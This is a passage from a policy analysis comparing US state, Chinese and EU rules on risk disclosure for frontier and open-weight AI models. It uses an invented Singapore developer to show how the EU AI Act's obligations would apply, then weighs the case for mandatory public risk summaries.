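
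The two laws differ more in enforcement. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer. New York's Department of Financial Services will have broad power to write and enforce further rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department could use that power to specify what a risk summary must contain, which would help readers more than repeating California's requirements.

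Both laws could miss important open-weight releases. By the estimate above, gpt-oss used about a thirtieth of the computing power that would make it a frontier model, so neither law would have required OpenAI to report on it. Both also exempt smaller companies from publishing risk assessments, however capable their models are. They would also be hard to enforce against a foreign developer without offices or customers in the state.

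The federal government opposes this kind of state regulation. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so a court would have to strike the law down or Congress override it. In March 2026, Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) still described the American approach as led by the states "in the absence of federal legislation".

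### China

Chinese rules apply mainly to services rather than published weights. The Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a company to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm if it offers the public a service able to influence public opinion. The Cyberspace Administration of China publishes the names of registered services but not their test results. It is unclear whether a company that only uploads weights is offering such a service, but most leading Chinese developers also run chatbots, which they must register.

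Since September 2025, services must also label AI-generated content with a visible notice and a hidden mark in the file's metadata. The labels help people recognise fake photographs but have little bearing on exploits or pathogens, and someone who runs the weights privately can omit them.

The assessments focus on content. A 2024 technical document from the national cybersecurity standards committee (TC260) calls for a refusal rate of at least 95% on a set of questions a model should decline. It mentions malware and biological and chemical weapons only as longer-term concerns. Because the test measures refusals, passing it is weak evidence about a downloadable model.

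None of these rules requires a developer to tell the public what its model can do in hacking or CBRN. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax have disclosed more than the rules require, and DeepSeek could drop its promise to summarise test results in its model cards without breaking them.

### A release from outside the EU

Suppose an invented company in Singapore, Tarn, trains a model with 100 billion active parameters (those the model uses for each piece of text) on 20 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb puts the training operations at six times the parameters times the tokens:

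6 × 10^11 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25

Tarn is just above the EU's threshold. It has an annual turnover of €200 million, has signed the Code, and plans to publish the weights on Hugging Face under the MIT licence.

Tarn's location makes no difference, because the EU AI Act covers providers in other countries that place a model on the EU market, and offering a download there counts. Tarn is the provider, not Hugging Face. The model's licence would normally qualify it for the open-source exemption, but the exemption doesn't apply because the model is presumed to pose systemic risk. Tarn must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass the threshold for that presumption, and must appoint a representative in the EU before release.

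| What Tarn must prepare | Who receives it |
|---|---|
| Technical documentation, including training compute and evaluation results | The AI Office, on request |
| Information on abilities and limits | Companies that build on the model |
| Copyright policy | No duty to publish |
| Summary of training content | The public |
| Safety and Security Model Report | The AI Office, before release |
| Summary of that report | The public, as necessary |
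| Reports of serious incidents | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

If Tarn launches a hosted version in Europe before it releases the weights, the model report is due before the hosted launch. Tarn would then have to revise its assessment before releasing the weights, to cover use of the model without Tarn's filters.

If Tarn ignored these duties, the Commission could fine it up to €15 million. The limit is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, and 3% of Tarn's turnover is only €6 million. The fine could be hard to collect from a company with no assets in Europe. Tarn could also have excluded the EU in its licence. A company that built the model into a European product would then take on the provider's duties.

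In the United States, Tarn would have no obligations under SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because its model was trained with about an eighth of the computing power at which those laws begin to apply. If it had used ten times as much, Tarn would be a frontier developer in California, but still too small to have to publish a risk assessment. The Chinese rules would apply only if someone used the model to offer a service to the public in mainland China.

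A European reader of Tarn's model card might therefore find only a training summary and a few paragraphs about risk, while the AI Office could have the scores, the safety margin and the reasons for release in its files.

### Whether the law should require more public disclosure

The case for a stricter duty is that regulators can do little after an open release. If the AI Office finds a serious error in a developer's report a month after the weights came out, software companies, hospitals, hosting firms and governments outside the EU have to respond, and none of them has seen the report. Publication also lets more people check the report. Readers of OpenAI's gpt-oss study, for example, could see that the competing models had no web browser and take that into account when judging the comparison. A confidential report gets that scrutiny only if one of a few dozen officials has time.

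The argument against such a duty is that it would bind the developers who least need it. A company with European customers would comply, while one without them could publish its weights without disclosing anything. If compliance is expensive or embarrassing enough, careful developers may keep their weights private or exclude Europe, leaving the public with fewer open models and no better information about the riskiest ones. De Gregorio makes a related argument that broad liability and monitoring rules implicitly favour closed models, because open-weight developers can't see or control how people use their work. A duty to publish bad results also gives developers a reason to test less thoroughly.

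This objection is strong against long forms and against duties that no open-weight developer could fulfil, such as monitoring every user. It is weaker against a short public summary for models above the EU's threshold. Developers of these models must already run the tests and be able to show the AI Office the results, so it would add little work to publish a capability result obtained without refusals, the comparison models and the name of any outside evaluator. Because the testing is compulsory, a developer that tested weakly to avoid bad results would risk a fine. Developers could still give details that might help an attacker only to the AI Office.
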